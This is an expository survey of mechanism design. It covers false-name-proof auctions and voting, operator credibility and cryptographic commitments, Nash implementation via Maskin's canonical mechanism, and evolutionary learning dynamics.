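Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004), in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions*, studied auctions of several items at once in which one bidder can pose as several, for example by using multiple email addresses. They proved that VCG is vulnerable to such false-name bids and that no auction of this kind can both resist them and always be efficient.

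A bidder can change who wins by bidding under two names. In one example, a company offers 10 for a pair of broadcasting licences and nothing for one alone. A rival values the pair at 8, so an honest bid loses. The rival instead bids 10 for the first licence under one name and 10 for the second under another. These bids win because they total 20. The rival pays nothing under either name, because the other bidders get a total value of 10 whether or not that name takes part.

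*Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) describes an auction in which bidders gain nothing by using false names. The auction does not guarantee an efficient outcome, but in the paper's simulations it produced more value than always selling everything as one bundle.

The results for voting are worse. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) explains that if nobody can gain by casting several votes, whether identical or different, the rule must be strategyproof and treat all voters alike. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, no deterministic rule can do both when there are three or more possible winners and preferences are unrestricted.

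In 2008, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer identified the voting rules, including those that use chance, that treat all options alike and let nobody gain by voting more than once or staying at home. Such a rule can pick an option at random, or it can draw two options at random and choose the one that every voter prefers, tossing a coin if they disagree. It can also choose between these two methods by lottery, but no other rule qualifies. The nine voters disagree about every pair, so A, B and C would each win with probability one third, and the ballots would make no difference.

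Restricting preferences helps somewhat. In the office, the median fails because the person who wants 25 degrees can add two more names and move it to 25. Staying at 21 unless everyone wants to move the same way still works, since extra names cannot create unanimity. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* reports a similar result for groups that choose any number of projects from a list: the rule must require either one vote or everyone's vote for each project. These rules resist false names because they don't count how many people want something. A single objector can therefore outweigh a thousand supporters, which is unacceptable for most public decisions.

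### Making identities scarce

The alternative is to stop people from having several names. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts the computer scientist John Douceur's result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

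Charging a fee for each name is the simplest defence, but the fee has to exceed what an extra name is worth. Dana's second name saves her 4 dollars, so a fee of 3 would not stop her. A fee above 4 would stop her, but it would also keep out honest participants, since Dana and Eli each gain only 2 by taking part under one name.

The fee also might not rise with the number of names. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines systems in which an attacker can buy a resource once and reuse it for many identities. *Beyond Identity Creation* (2026) proposes requiring every identity to finish a fresh computation before a shared deadline in each period to stay active. In its tests, one processor core could keep about 80,000 identities active when each only had to send a signed message, but just one when each had to do the computation. This makes it expensive to keep many false names active, but someone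 who owns 1,000 cores can still have 1,000 votes.

Checking that each name belongs to a different person comes closer to one person, one vote. World ID, for example, uses biometric verification to issue each person a single credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that such systems work only to the extent that people cannot sell or share their credentials or let software use them. Someone who buys a hundred credentials has a hundred votes, even if the biometric check never made a mistake. Participants must also trust whoever performs the checks, because an operator who can approve names may be able to invent some.

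### Can the operator be trusted to follow the rules?

In the simplest case of VCG, a single item goes to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. With bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the person who bid 6 pays 4. This second-price auction is strategyproof for bidders. But if the bids are secret, the auctioneer can tell the winner that the second-highest bid was 5.90.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, formalize this worry. They assume that the operator communicates with each participant privately and that participants do not tell each other what they see. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that it could have happened under the rules given some preferences of the other participants. A mechanism is credible if the operator does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation.

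The pivotal mechanism fails this test if the operator keeps the money. The operator can pretend that Fay reported a loss of 8, then charge Dana 5 and Eli 2. Each charge has an innocent explanation. Dana and Eli could compare bills without finding an inconsistency, because the same false report explains both. Only Fay could expose the lie. The second-price auction has the same weakness. Akbarpour and Li show that if even one bidder will not share information, the auctioneer can cheat by misrepresenting that bidder.

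Their main result is a trilemma for a seller who wants the highest expected revenue. It assumes that only the winner pays, that bidders know their own values, and that those values come independently from the same well-behaved distribution. An auction can then have any two of the following properties, but not all three:

| Auction | Single round of sealed bids | Strategyproof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
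| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| First-price (the winner pays their own bid) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ascending (the price rises until one bidder remains) | No | Yes | Yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner knows the price in advance, so the auctioneer cannot exaggerate it. However, bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. In an ascending auction, the auctioneer can invent rival bids, but each one risks driving away the last real bidder. With the right reserve price (the minimum at which the seller will sell), that risk is never worth taking. If the reserve is too low, the auctioneer gains by inventing bids up to the right reserve price.

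The problem also arises in practice. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) reports that major online advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions out of a desire for transparency. To make the operator credible, they gave up strategyproofness for bidders.

Credibility also depends on what the operator knows. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller has a private cost of parting with the item, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction stops being credible, because the seller can gain by manipulating the reserve price, but the ascending auction can still be credible.

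Voters can't check a result the way the winner of a first-price auction can check the price against their own bid. If each of the nine voters sees only their own ballot and the announced winner, the operator can announce any of the three options without any of them detecting a lie. A supporter of B who hears that A won can't rule out that the other eight all voted for A. Every false result is therefore safe by Akbarpour and Li's definition, and an operator who cares who wins has no reason to count honestly. An election needs evidence that voters can check together, such as published ballots or observers at the count.

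### When the participants run the process

Participants can avoid trusting an operator by having their own computers do the work. *Specification Faithfulness in Networks with Rational Nodes* (Shneidman and Parkes, 2004) begins with a network in which the most powerful computer is meant to take on a heavy task. Each owner would rather avoid the job, and so may understate their machine's power, alter messages from others or change the program.

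A distributed design is faithful if following all of its instructions is an ex post Nash equilibrium: no participant would gain by deviating, even knowing everyone else's private information, as long as the others follow the instructions. This has to hold for what participants reveal about themselves, the messages they pass on and the calculations they perform. If the instructions compute the agreed rule, the equilibrium outcome is the one the rule prescribes for people's true preferences.

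Shneidman and Parkes prove that a design is faithful if it meets the following conditions:

- The same mechanism would be strategyproof with a trusted centre.
- Passing messages on correctly is always best, whatever a participant does about revealing information and calculating.
- Calculating correctly is always best, whatever a participant does about revealing information and passing on messages.

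The last two conditions need some enforcement. Shneidman and Parkes's main example is internet routing, where independent networks carry each other's traffic and VCG payments reward them for stating their true costs. Because the networks calculate the routes and payments themselves, each could falsify the results. Shneidman and Parkes therefore have every neighbour of a network repeat that network's calculations. A bank compares the answers and refuses to start the next stage if they disagree. If a network later misreports its payments, the bank fines it slightly more than it stood to gain.

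This guarantee is weaker than strategyproofness because honesty is best only if the others follow the instructions. A participant can't rely on a payment that someone else has miscalculated. *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* (2013) reaches the same conclusion about a wider class of Groves-style payments, which can make following an algorithm's instructions an equilibrium but generally not a dominant strategy. The routing design also assumes that neighbours do not collude, and it still needs a bank that everyone trusts. However, the design reduces the operator's job to comparing answers and collecting fines, which is easier to monitor than the whole calculation.

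### Public code, audits and cryptographic commitments

Public code lets people check what the rule is and whether it is strategyproof, but not whether the operator is running that code or whether the reports fed into it are real. If the reports are published too, anyone can repeat the calculation, and the false charges to Dana and Eli would be exposed as soon as Fay looked at her own entry. But Dana could also check that Eli had claimed +100 as promised, and in an election, someone who buys votes could check how the sellers voted.

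Auditors can see reports that the public cannot, but they need their own reasons to be honest. *Market tallies* (2026), which studies trading systems that rely on certified public counts, lists possible reasons such as legal liability, reputation, occasional checks and conflicting interests among the certifiers. Akbarpour and Li doubt that third parties are neutral, since auction houses usually earn a commission on the sale price. Reputation can help when an operator runs thousands of similar auctions and bidders can look for patterns in the data. It helps less with a one-time sale, such as the privatisation of a state company.

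A cryptographic commitment lets a sender fix a message without revealing it and later prove what it was. Ferreira and Weinberg use commitments to build a two-round second-price auction. In the first round, bidders send commitments to their bids, which the auctioneer forwards to everyone. In the second, the bidders reveal the bids. The auctioneer cannot invent a bid after seeing the real ones, because every bid was fixed in the first round.

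The simple version still fails because the auctioneer can seal fake bids at every price from 1 to 20, wait for the real bids of 5 and 10, and open only the fakes below 10. The winner then pays 9 instead of 5. Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining anyone who leaves a bid unopened and giving the fine to the winner. A large enough fine makes the auction credible when very high valuations are sufficiently rare. For some other valuation distributions that auction theorists commonly study, no fine is large enough, even with a single real buyer.

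Commitments can keep the rule itself secret. Goethe once offered a publisher a poem on the condition that the bid matched or exceeded a secret price, which Goethe's lawyer held in a sealed note. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) replaces the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing why. The designer commits to a hidden mechanism, proves that it is strategyproof, collects the reports and proves that the outcome follows from them.

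The guarantee holds only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve in practice. It also covers only the properties that the designer chooses to prove, so a hidden rule could be strategyproof and still favour the designer's friends. The final check uses everyone's reports, so the method hides the rule but not the reports. The method can prove that an outcome follows from four reports of +10, +10, +3 and −7, but not that four people sent them.

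## Rules that tolerate strategy and still reach the right outcome

Maskin's table for the energy authority is an example of Nash implementation. People may send whatever messages serve them best, but every Nash equilibrium must lead to an outcome that the rule prescribes for their true preferences. Participants no longer need a dominant strategy, so Gibbard's theorem about mechanisms does not apply.

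### Why one honest equilibrium is not enough

Gibbard's argument about a computer that acts for people also applies to equilibria, provided that each person's equilibrium message depends only on their own preferences. Honest reports to the computer then form an equilibrium with the same outcome, a result called the revelation principle. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) points out that the principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only equilibrium.

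Adding a third consumer, Carol, to Maskin's example shows the problem. The authority's rule still prescribes oil in state 1 and gas in state 2.

| | Ranking in state 1 | Ranking in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Bob | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| Carol | coal, oil, gas, nuclear | coal, oil, gas, nuclear |

The authority asks all three which state holds and follows the majority. Because one person cannot overturn a unanimous answer, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is a unanimous lie. In another equilibrium, all three play dominant strategies. As before, Alice always answers "state 2" and Bob always answers "state 1". Carol prefers oil to gas in both states, so she always answers "state 1" too, and the authority chooses oil every time. This equilibrium seems a better prediction than honesty.

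Sometimes only a less direct mechanism removes the bad equilibria. *What it is to Obey* (2026) constructs a two-person game in which every mechanism that simply recommends actions has a bad equilibrium alongside the good one. A less direct mechanism for the same game has only the good equilibrium.

### Maskin monotonicity and Solomon's judgment

Mechanisms of this kind can implement only rules that satisfy Maskin monotonicity. When preferences change, such a rule must keep prescribing an option unless that option has fallen below some other option in somebody's ranking. This condition extends the monotonicity of strategyproof voting rules to rules that may prescribe several outcomes.

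If X is the outcome of an equilibrium, nobody can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own message. Now suppose preferences change, but no alternative overtakes X in anyone's ranking. Nobody can gain by changing their message now either, so the same messages are still an equilibrium with outcome X. The mechanism therefore implements the rule only if the rule still prescribes X.

Solomon's rule fails this test. In the Bible story, two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon wants to give it to its mother. Serrano (2003), in *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, gives the women, Ann and Beth, the following rankings (leaving out a fourth outcome that both always rank last):

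| Rank | Ann, if Ann is the mother | Beth, if Ann is the mother | Ann, if Beth is the mother | Beth, if Beth is the mother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann gets the baby | Beth gets the baby | Ann gets the baby | Beth gets the baby |
| 2 | Beth gets the baby | Cut the baby in half | Cut the baby in half | Ann gets the baby |
| 3 | Cut the baby in half | Ann gets the baby | Beth gets the baby | Cut the baby in half |

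If the mother is Beth rather than Ann, giving the baby to Ann is still Ann's first choice, and it rises from third to second in Beth's ranking. Neither woman ranks this outcome lower, yet Solomon's rule no longer selects it, so no mechanism can implement the rule in Nash equilibrium.

In Serrano's version of the story, Solomon asks both women who the mother is. He follows their answer if they agree and cuts the baby in half if they don't. Suppose Ann is the mother. If both women were going to name Ann, Beth would change her answer, because she would rather see the baby cut in half than let Ann have it. If both were going to name Beth, neither would change her answer, because Beth would get the baby and Ann would rather lose it than have it killed. Unless the women choose their answers at random, this is the only equilibrium, and it gives the baby to the wrong woman. Solomon got the right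 result by changing the rules midway and giving Ann the baby when she gave up her claim. If Beth had expected that, she would probably have given up her claim too.

### The canonical mechanism

Maskin (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*, proved that monotonicity and "no veto power" are together sufficient when there are at least three participants. No veto power means that the rule must prescribe any option that everyone, or everyone but one person, ranks first. The paper had circulated since 1977.

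The proof uses one design, the canonical mechanism, that works for every rule meeting both conditions. In it, each participant names a state, an outcome and a whole number.

1. **Everyone agrees.** If all of them name the same state and an outcome that the rule prescribes for it, they get that outcome.
2. **One person objects.** The mechanism looks up the objector's ranking in the state that the others named. If that ranking puts the objector's proposal above the agreed outcome, the agreed outcome stands. Otherwise, the objector gets the proposal.
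3. **Several people disagree.** In all other cases, whoever named the highest number gets the outcome they named.

Suppose state 2 holds, but Alice, Bob and Carol all claim that it is state 1 and name oil. Alice can object and propose nuclear power instead. If the others were telling the truth, nuclear power would be her last choice and she would gain nothing by proposing it, so the authority accepts. Nuclear power is actually her favourite in state 2, so she gains by objecting, and the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

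The same trick does not work when the shared report is true. If everyone truthfully names state 2 and gas, the authority can see that Alice prefers nuclear power to gas, so it rejects her proposal. But if state 1 holds and everyone falsely names state 2, Bob can gain by proposing nuclear power. Monotonicity guarantees that someone can make such an objection whenever a false agreement would produce the wrong outcome.

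The process also cannot settle after Alice's objection. Bob can give a third answer, naming oil and a higher number than anyone else. Alice and Carol would then want to name a higher number than Bob's. All three have different favourites, so somebody always wants to beat the highest number. If all but one of the participants shared a favourite, the process could settle on it, but then the second condition, no veto power, ensures that the rule prescribes that favourite. Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, showed that a designer can do without this condition by adding lotteries or awards, which are never used in equilibrium.

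The second step fails with only two participants. If Alice names state 1 and Bob names state 2, nobody can tell which of them named the true state. The designer needs an outcome for this mismatch that neither would lie to get. Maskin's original table has such outcomes, coal and nuclear power, but they don't always exist. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjöström, 2002) shows that with two people and unrestricted rankings, a rule that never picks an option they both rank below another can be implemented only if it is dictatorial. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) cites a similar result for bargaining, that no solution can be Nash-implemented if it is efficient and treats the two sides alike.

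### The complaint about integer games

The most criticised part of the canonical mechanism is the integer game, in which whoever names the highest number wins. Cabrales (1996), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, quotes the economist John Moore, who called it an "unconvincing device". The game excludes bad outcomes only because there is no largest number, so no one who wants to win has a best choice, but real people who disagreed would have to stop somewhere.

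A "modulo game" replaces the race with a finite game. Each of the three consumers names a number from 1 to 3, and the remainder when the sum is divided by 3 determines whose proposal wins. This creates a new problem if people can choose at random. Suppose state 1 holds and all three say so, but each names their own favourite fuel and draws a number at random. Each wins with probability one third, and none can improve their chances alone, so this is an equilibrium. It produces gas, nuclear power or coal, but never oil, the only fuel the rule prescribes.

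Serrano replies that integer games are only a method of proof, and that people can design more realistic mechanisms for particular problems. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but anyone building a real process still has to design the mechanism. *Correlated equilibrium implementation* (Banerjee, Chen and Sun, 2025) gives a finite mechanism with neither device for any Maskin-monotonic rule that picks one outcome. Participants report everyone's preferences, and a person's report about themselves can challenge what others have said about them. Anyone who is challenged pays a fine, though in equilibrium nobody has to. The mechanism requires an operator who can charge fines and participants who know each other's preferences.

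### Relying on people to discard bad strategies

A strategy is weakly dominated if it is never better than some other strategy and is sometimes worse. If people never use such strategies, a designer can implement many rules that are not monotonic. When X rises in someone's ranking, the message that led to X remains a best reply, but it may become weakly dominated, in which case the bad equilibrium disappears. The designer only needs somebody's ranking of two outcomes to differ between the states. Solomon's case meets this condition because Ann prefers losing the baby to having it cut in half only if she is the mother.

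*Implementation in Undominated Nash Equilibria without Integer Games* (Sjöström, 1994) uses two rounds of eliminating dominated strategies. At least three people are dividing goods, and each reports their own preferences and those of two neighbours. Maskin and Sjöström explain that the only dominated strategies are those that misreport one's own preferences, so people discard them first. Once everyone is truthful about their own preferences, any report about a neighbour that differs from the neighbour's own report is strictly dominated, meaning some other report is always better. Everyone therefore tells the truth about their neighbours too.

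Such designs can give people only a weak incentive to be honest about themselves. In a related two-person mechanism, being honest about yourself helps you only if the other person makes a kind of announcement that guarantees that person nothing. Sjöström's mechanism avoids this weakness.

Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, proved that with three or more people and very mild assumptions about preferences, a finite mechanism can implement any rule approximately. There is some chance of a different outcome, but the designer can make it as small as they like. In 1994, Abreu and Matsushima eliminated that chance by adding small fines.

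Cabrales describes the 1994 mechanism in detail. Participants report their own preferences, then those of one neighbour, and then everyone's preferences many times over. The mechanism picks one of these repeated reports at random and applies the rule to the profile that all, or all but one, of the participants gave in it. If too few agree, it picks an arbitrary outcome. There are three fines:

- for a report about a neighbour that contradicts the neighbour's own;
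- for being the first to depart, in the repeated reports, from the profile that the reports about neighbours add up to;
- for being the only person to disagree with the others in one of the repeated reports.

If anyone departs from that profile, there is also a small chance that the mechanism gives a randomly chosen participant an outcome based on their reported preferences. Lying about your own preferences can therefore hurt you and can never help, so people rule out those lies first. They then describe their neighbours correctly to avoid the first fine. The profile is now true and nobody wants to be the first to depart from it, so everyone is honest in the first repeated report. This makes honesty best in the second, and so on to the last.

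Repeating the reports keeps the fines small. Suppose the decision is worth at most $1,000 to anyone, and each person makes 1,000 reports. Each report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of determining the outcome, so a lie in one of them is worth at most $1 on average, and a fine slightly above $1 can deter it. But the argument now has about a thousand steps, and every participant must trust the others to follow all of them. If people follow only the first three steps, small fines do little to deter lying.

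Mechanisms with stages replace this long chain of reasoning with a sequence of moves. In a two-person version that Maskin and Sjöström describe, both people name the state, and the rule's outcome follows if they agree. If they disagree, one of them pays a large fine and then chooses between two options, which that person would rank differently in the two named states. If the choice supports the other person's claim, the other person gets a bonus. Otherwise, the other person pays the fine too. In theory, both people name the true state. Experimenters have tested staged mechanisms in the laboratory.

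Threats of this kind work only if they are final. Maskin and Sjöström note that some of these mechanisms stop working if people can renegotiate a bad outcome afterwards, especially when there are only two participants. A computer may be better than a person at carrying out a threat, but it cannot stop people from trading what it gives them.

### What participants have to know

All these mechanisms assume that participants know one another's preferences and only the operator does not. This is reasonable in Serrano's example of a home owner and a building contractor, who both know what happened during the work even if neither could prove it in court. But with only nine voters ranking three options, there are more than 10 million possible preference profiles, and the canonical mechanism relies on each voter to name the right one.

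Mechanisms that rely on people discarding dominated strategies are attractive because they can implement some non-monotonic rules when people know each other's preferences. If such a mechanism must also work when people are very slightly unsure of each other's preferences, then with strict preferences it can implement only monotonic rules.

When people know only how likely one another's various preferences are, honest reporting must be an equilibrium for any mechanism to work. There may still be bad equilibria, so the rule must also satisfy a version of monotonicity adapted to uncertainty. People might instead reach an equilibrium by trial and error, a possibility studied in evolutionary models.

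### Which rules this helps

For ordinary elections, Nash implementation is almost no help. By the Muller–Satterthwaite theorem, a monotonic rule must be dictatorial if it always picks one winner, accepts every strict ranking and has at least three possible winners. Plurality is not monotonic, as the example with nine voters shows. A wins there on the alphabetical tie-break, but if the ninth voter comes to prefer B to C, B wins, even though A has not fallen in anyone's ranking. So no mechanism can implement plurality in Nash equilibrium, and the same is true of the Borda count.

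Rules that allow several winners can be implemented even when people act strategically. One such rule rejects an option only if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. This rule is monotonic and satisfies no veto power, so the canonical mechanism implements it for three or more people. But for the nine voters it accepts A, B and C, and each is the outcome of some equilibrium, so the mechanism does what the rule requires without helping the voters choose among the three.

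Even mechanisms that rely on people discarding dominated strategies cannot implement a rule whose result changes with how strongly people feel when their rankings of the available outcomes stay the same. If their rankings did not change, people would have the same reasons to act, so the mechanism would lead to the same outcomes.

The approach is much more useful for dividing goods. Serrano considers two people who trade two goods. One starts with 3 units of the first good and 9 of the second, and the other with 9 and 3. Both value a bundle by multiplying the two quantities. At competitive market prices, both end up with 6 units of each good, for a value of 36. If the second person pretends to care more about the first good, the prices shift, and that person gets about 7.4 units of it and 5.3 of the other, worth about 39 to them. So asking people for their preferences and computing the market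 outcome is not strategyproof.

The market rule is monotonic as long as everyone ends up with some of every good. The no-veto-power condition holds automatically, because no two people who want more for themselves will agree on the best division. With three or more traders who know each other's preferences, a mechanism can therefore implement the market outcome in Nash equilibrium, even though each trader could gain by lying if the operator simply asked for their preferences.

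## Evolutionary models: does a population reach the intended outcome and stay there?

The mechanisms in the last section give the right outcome in equilibrium, but people first have to reach that equilibrium. In evolutionary models, a population uses the same mechanism repeatedly, and its members adjust their messages by simple rules, such as copying people who are doing well. They don't need to work out the equilibrium in advance. In the models below, preferences and population size stay fixed while people learn, which makes the designer's task easier than it would be in a real society.

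### How the models describe learning

A process converges if it eventually settles into a state. A state is stable if the population returns to it or stays close after a small disturbance. Drift is change that payoffs don't cause, such as when people switch between messages that earn the same amount or when newcomers bring their own habits. A population can converge to the right outcome and later drift away from it.

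In the replicator dynamics, a message's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average:

*growth rate of a message's share = its payoff − the average payoff*

If 40% of people use a message that earns 2.1 and the average payoff is 2, that share grows at a rate of 10%, or 4 percentage points per unit of time. The model comes from biology, but economists also use it to describe imitation and learning by trial and error. A message that nobody uses cannot spread, so the models usually start with at least a few people using each message.

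In better-response dynamics, people revise their messages one at a time and may switch to any message that does at least as well for them as their current one, given the others' current messages. In best-reply dynamics, people who revise choose a message that does best against the others' current messages.

Nobody in these models plans ahead. Someone who accepts a loss now in order to steer the group later is outside their scope.

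### How a lie can survive although honesty is better

Suppose lying gives a payoff 1 lower than honesty against a certain type of opponent, and the same payoff against everyone else. Lying is then weakly dominated, so a designer might expect people to stop lying.

Suppose that at the start half the population lies, and half of the opponents are of the type against which lying lowers a player's payoff by 1. These opponents always earn 1 less than the others, so under the replicator dynamics their share at time *t* is 1/(1 + e^t). This share is also the average payoff lost by lying at that time.

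The odds of lying to honesty are the number of liars per honest person. Under the replicator dynamics, these odds shrink at a rate equal to the difference between the two payoffs, which here is the average cost of lying. Over all time, the cost adds up to

*∫₀^∞ 1/(1 + e^t) dt = ln 2*

The odds therefore fall by a factor of e^(ln 2) = 2, from 1:1 to 1:2, so one third of the population never stops lying.

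| Time | Opponents of the costly type | People who lie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 40.6% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 36.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| Long run | 0% | 33.3% |

Lying is always the worse choice, but the opponents who punish it disappear before everyone has stopped lying. If 90% of people lied at the start, about 82% would still lie at the end.

The result depends on how quickly the punishment fades. If the share of opponents against whom lying lowers the payoff fell only as 1/(2 + *t*), the losses from lying would add up without limit and lying would die out. Lying would also die out if it always lowered the liar's payoff by some fixed amount, however small. Under best-reply dynamics, everyone who revises their strategy switches to honesty as long as it has any advantage, so fewer than 1% would still be lying by time 5.

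### Sjöström's mechanism under two kinds of learning

Cabrales and Ponti (2000), in *Implementation, Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found the same problem in Sjöström's mechanism, where people report their own preferences and those of two neighbours. What you say about yourself affects your payoff only if the other participants disagree whenever two of them describe the same person. Such disagreements leave at least one person with nothing, so people learn to avoid them, and the incentive to be honest about yourself fades.

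In a simple example, Gus, Hana and Ivy are dividing one unit of a good. Ivy's ideal share is either a third or a half. All three know which, but the planner does not. The rule is deliberately designed so that Ivy always has a reason to lie. It gives her half if she wants a third, and a third if she wants half. Suppose she wants half, so the rule prescribes equal shares.

Ivy, Gus and Hana each report what Ivy wants. Gus and Hana each do best by matching Ivy's report. Ivy gains 1/6 by being honest if Gus and Hana disagree, and nothing if they agree. So if all three lie, nobody can gain by changing only their own report, and Ivy gets her half.

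Now put a large population in each role. There are two groups of equilibria:

- Everyone in Gus's and Hana's roles lies, and at most 3/7 of the people in Ivy's role are honest.
- Everyone in Gus's and Hana's roles is honest, and so are at least half of the people in Ivy's role.

Cabrales and Ponti proved that the population always ends up in one of these groups under any monotonic dynamics (such as the replicator dynamics), where messages with higher payoffs spread faster. Suppose 1% of the people in Gus's and Hana's roles are honest at first, and 20% in Ivy's. The honest 1% disappear so quickly that honesty in Ivy's role rises only to about 20.4%, and the population settles on the lie.

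Even in the second group of equilibria, up to half of the people in Ivy's role may keep lying, and Gus and Hana lose their shares whenever they contradict one of these lies. In the full mechanism, the population can end up unanimously reporting any preference profile, true or false, depending on where it starts.

Drift, a small inflow of newcomers who have not yet learned anything, can help here. Cabrales and Ponti added such newcomers to the model, with half of those in Gus's and Hana's roles being honest. If more than about 2.2% of the newcomers in Ivy's role are honest too, the lying equilibria no longer hold, and the only remaining resting point is close to an honest equilibrium. If fewer are honest, a stable lying state also remains.

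Under best-reply dynamics, by contrast, the population always reaches full honesty and the planner's outcome, provided that every message is in use at the start. But best-reply dynamics are a very demanding assumption, because they require people to respond just as strongly to a tiny advantage as to a large one. The 1996 version of Cabrales and Ponti's paper shows that lying can survive even if people react to small differences far more strongly than the replicator dynamics assume. The experiments that Cabrales and Ponti cite also fit gradual learning better than best replies, so the result that lying can survive seems the better guide to this mechanism.

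### An agreement that lasts and one that drifts

The canonical mechanism, with its much-criticised integer game, does better. Cabrales used a form of better-response dynamics in which many people play each role and one person at a time may change their message. The population reaches an outcome that the rule prescribes with probability one, and then stays there for good. The proof needs some assumptions:

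- Someone who objects to a true report ends up strictly worse off.
- The designer can punish any other lone dissenter without hurting the rest, for instance by fining the dissenter and sharing out the money.
- Nobody prefers another participant's favourite outcome to the one that the rule prescribes.

The last assumption is reasonable when people divide goods and each would most like to take everything. It fails for the nine voters if the rule prescribes C, because each supporter of A would rather have the favourite of the other three.

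The integer game keeps disagreements from settling, so people keep changing their messages until they happen to agree. If they agree on something false that leads to a wrong outcome, someone objects and the messages start changing again. If they agree on the truth, anyone who changes their message does worse, so nobody does.

Cabrales also replaced the integer game with a penalty on everyone when disagreement is widespread. This creates bad equilibria, because no one can end the disagreement alone. But while the penalty applies, a person who changes their message is usually no worse off, so people drift from one message to another until they agree.

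A population could take a very long time to reach the intended outcome. Suppose five people choose at random among 100 possible preference profiles. The chance that four particular people all name the true one is one in 100 million. Cabrales left open how quickly the population converges and accepted that this might be critics' best argument against such mechanisms.

In the 1994 Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, costless changes do harm. Better-response dynamics can lead the population to the right outcome, but they can also lead it away again:

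1. Everyone is honest. One person then misreports their own preferences, which costs nothing, because the mechanism uses these reports only when somebody departs from the agreed profile.
2. The neighbour who describes this person now pays a fine for contradicting them, and switches to the false description to avoid it.
3. The descriptions of neighbours now add up to a false profile. Anyone who gives the true profile in the first repeated report therefore counts as departing from the agreement, so people switch to the false one. The same happens in the second repeated report, and so on to the last.

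No step leaves the person who takes it worse off. The population can reach the outcome for any false profile by repeating the sequence with other people.

Abreu and Matsushima's 1992 mechanism prevents the first step by always leaving a small chance that someone's report about themselves decides the outcome. Lying about yourself then lowers your expected payoff, and Cabrales showed that better-response dynamics converge and stay put. But this is also the chance that the mechanism departs from the rule. Suppose five people face a decision worth at most $1,000 to each. In Cabrales's version of the mechanism, a 1% chance makes an honest report about yourself worth at most $2. If the designer reduces the chance to 0.1% to follow the rule more closely, that limit falls to 20 cents.

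If people ignore differences that small, the agreement can drift as it does in the 1994 mechanism. A designer therefore has to balance closeness to the rule against stability. The trade-off is mild if each participant has a lot at stake, but in a large public decision most people have little at stake.

### Which rules can succeed under better-response dynamics

These results concern particular mechanisms, and a better design might avoid their faults. Cabrales and Serrano (2007), in *Implementation in Adaptive Better-Response Dynamics*, asked which rules at least one mechanism can implement when people follow better-response dynamics. A mechanism succeeds only if the population always ends up at the prescribed outcome, whatever people's true preferences and wherever the population starts.

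The condition they found is called quasimonotonicity. Suppose the rule prescribes X, and preferences then change. If everything that each person ranked strictly below X is still strictly below it for that person, a quasimonotonic rule must continue to prescribe X. In symbols, where *f* is the rule and θ and φ are preference profiles:

*If, for every person i and outcome z, f(θ) ≻ z under i's preferences in θ implies f(θ) ≻ z under i's preferences in φ, then f(φ) = f(θ).*

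This differs from Maskin monotonicity only in how it treats ties. Suppose the only change is in how one person compares X with Y:

| Before | After | Maskin monotonicity | Quasimonotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X better than Y | X and Y tied | Must keep X | May drop X |
| X and Y tied | Y better than X | May drop X | Must keep X |

When no voter's ranking contains ties, the two conditions are the same. Plurality and the Borda count therefore fail here too, even when voters learn by trial and error.

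To prove that a rule must be quasimonotonic, suppose a mechanism succeeds and the true profile is θ. In the long run, the population sends only messages that lead to f(θ). If one person then changes their message, the outcome must either remain f(θ) or become strictly worse for that person. If the change led to another outcome at least as good for them, they would sometimes make it, and the population would not stay at f(θ).

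Now let the true profile be φ, and suppose that every outcome strictly worse than f(θ) for a person under θ is still strictly worse for that person under φ. If the population starts with the same messages, nobody will make a change that leads away from f(θ), so the population stays there. But the mechanism is supposed to lead to f(φ), so f(φ) must equal f(θ).

Cabrales and Serrano also proved that quasimonotonicity is enough under the following conditions:

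- People are dividing goods, and there are at least three of them.
- Each cares only about their own share and always wants more.
- The rule guarantees everyone at least a small amount of every good.

In their mechanism, everyone names a preference profile and a division of the goods. If all agree on a profile and on the division the rule prescribes for it, they get that division. If one person dissents and their proposal would be strictly worse for them according to the profile the others named, the mechanism carries out the proposal. If it would not be strictly worse, the mechanism takes a little from the dissenter's share and leaves everyone else's alone. If more than one person dissents, nobody gets anything.

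When nobody gets anything, people lose nothing by changing their messages, so they can drift towards agreement. If they agree on a false profile and somebody can object without losing by it, the process can start again. If nobody can, quasimonotonicity guarantees that the outcome is right anyway.

The published version, *Implementation in adaptive better-response dynamics*, extends the results beyond the division of goods. The guaranteed minimum becomes a requirement that the rule never pick anyone's worst outcome.

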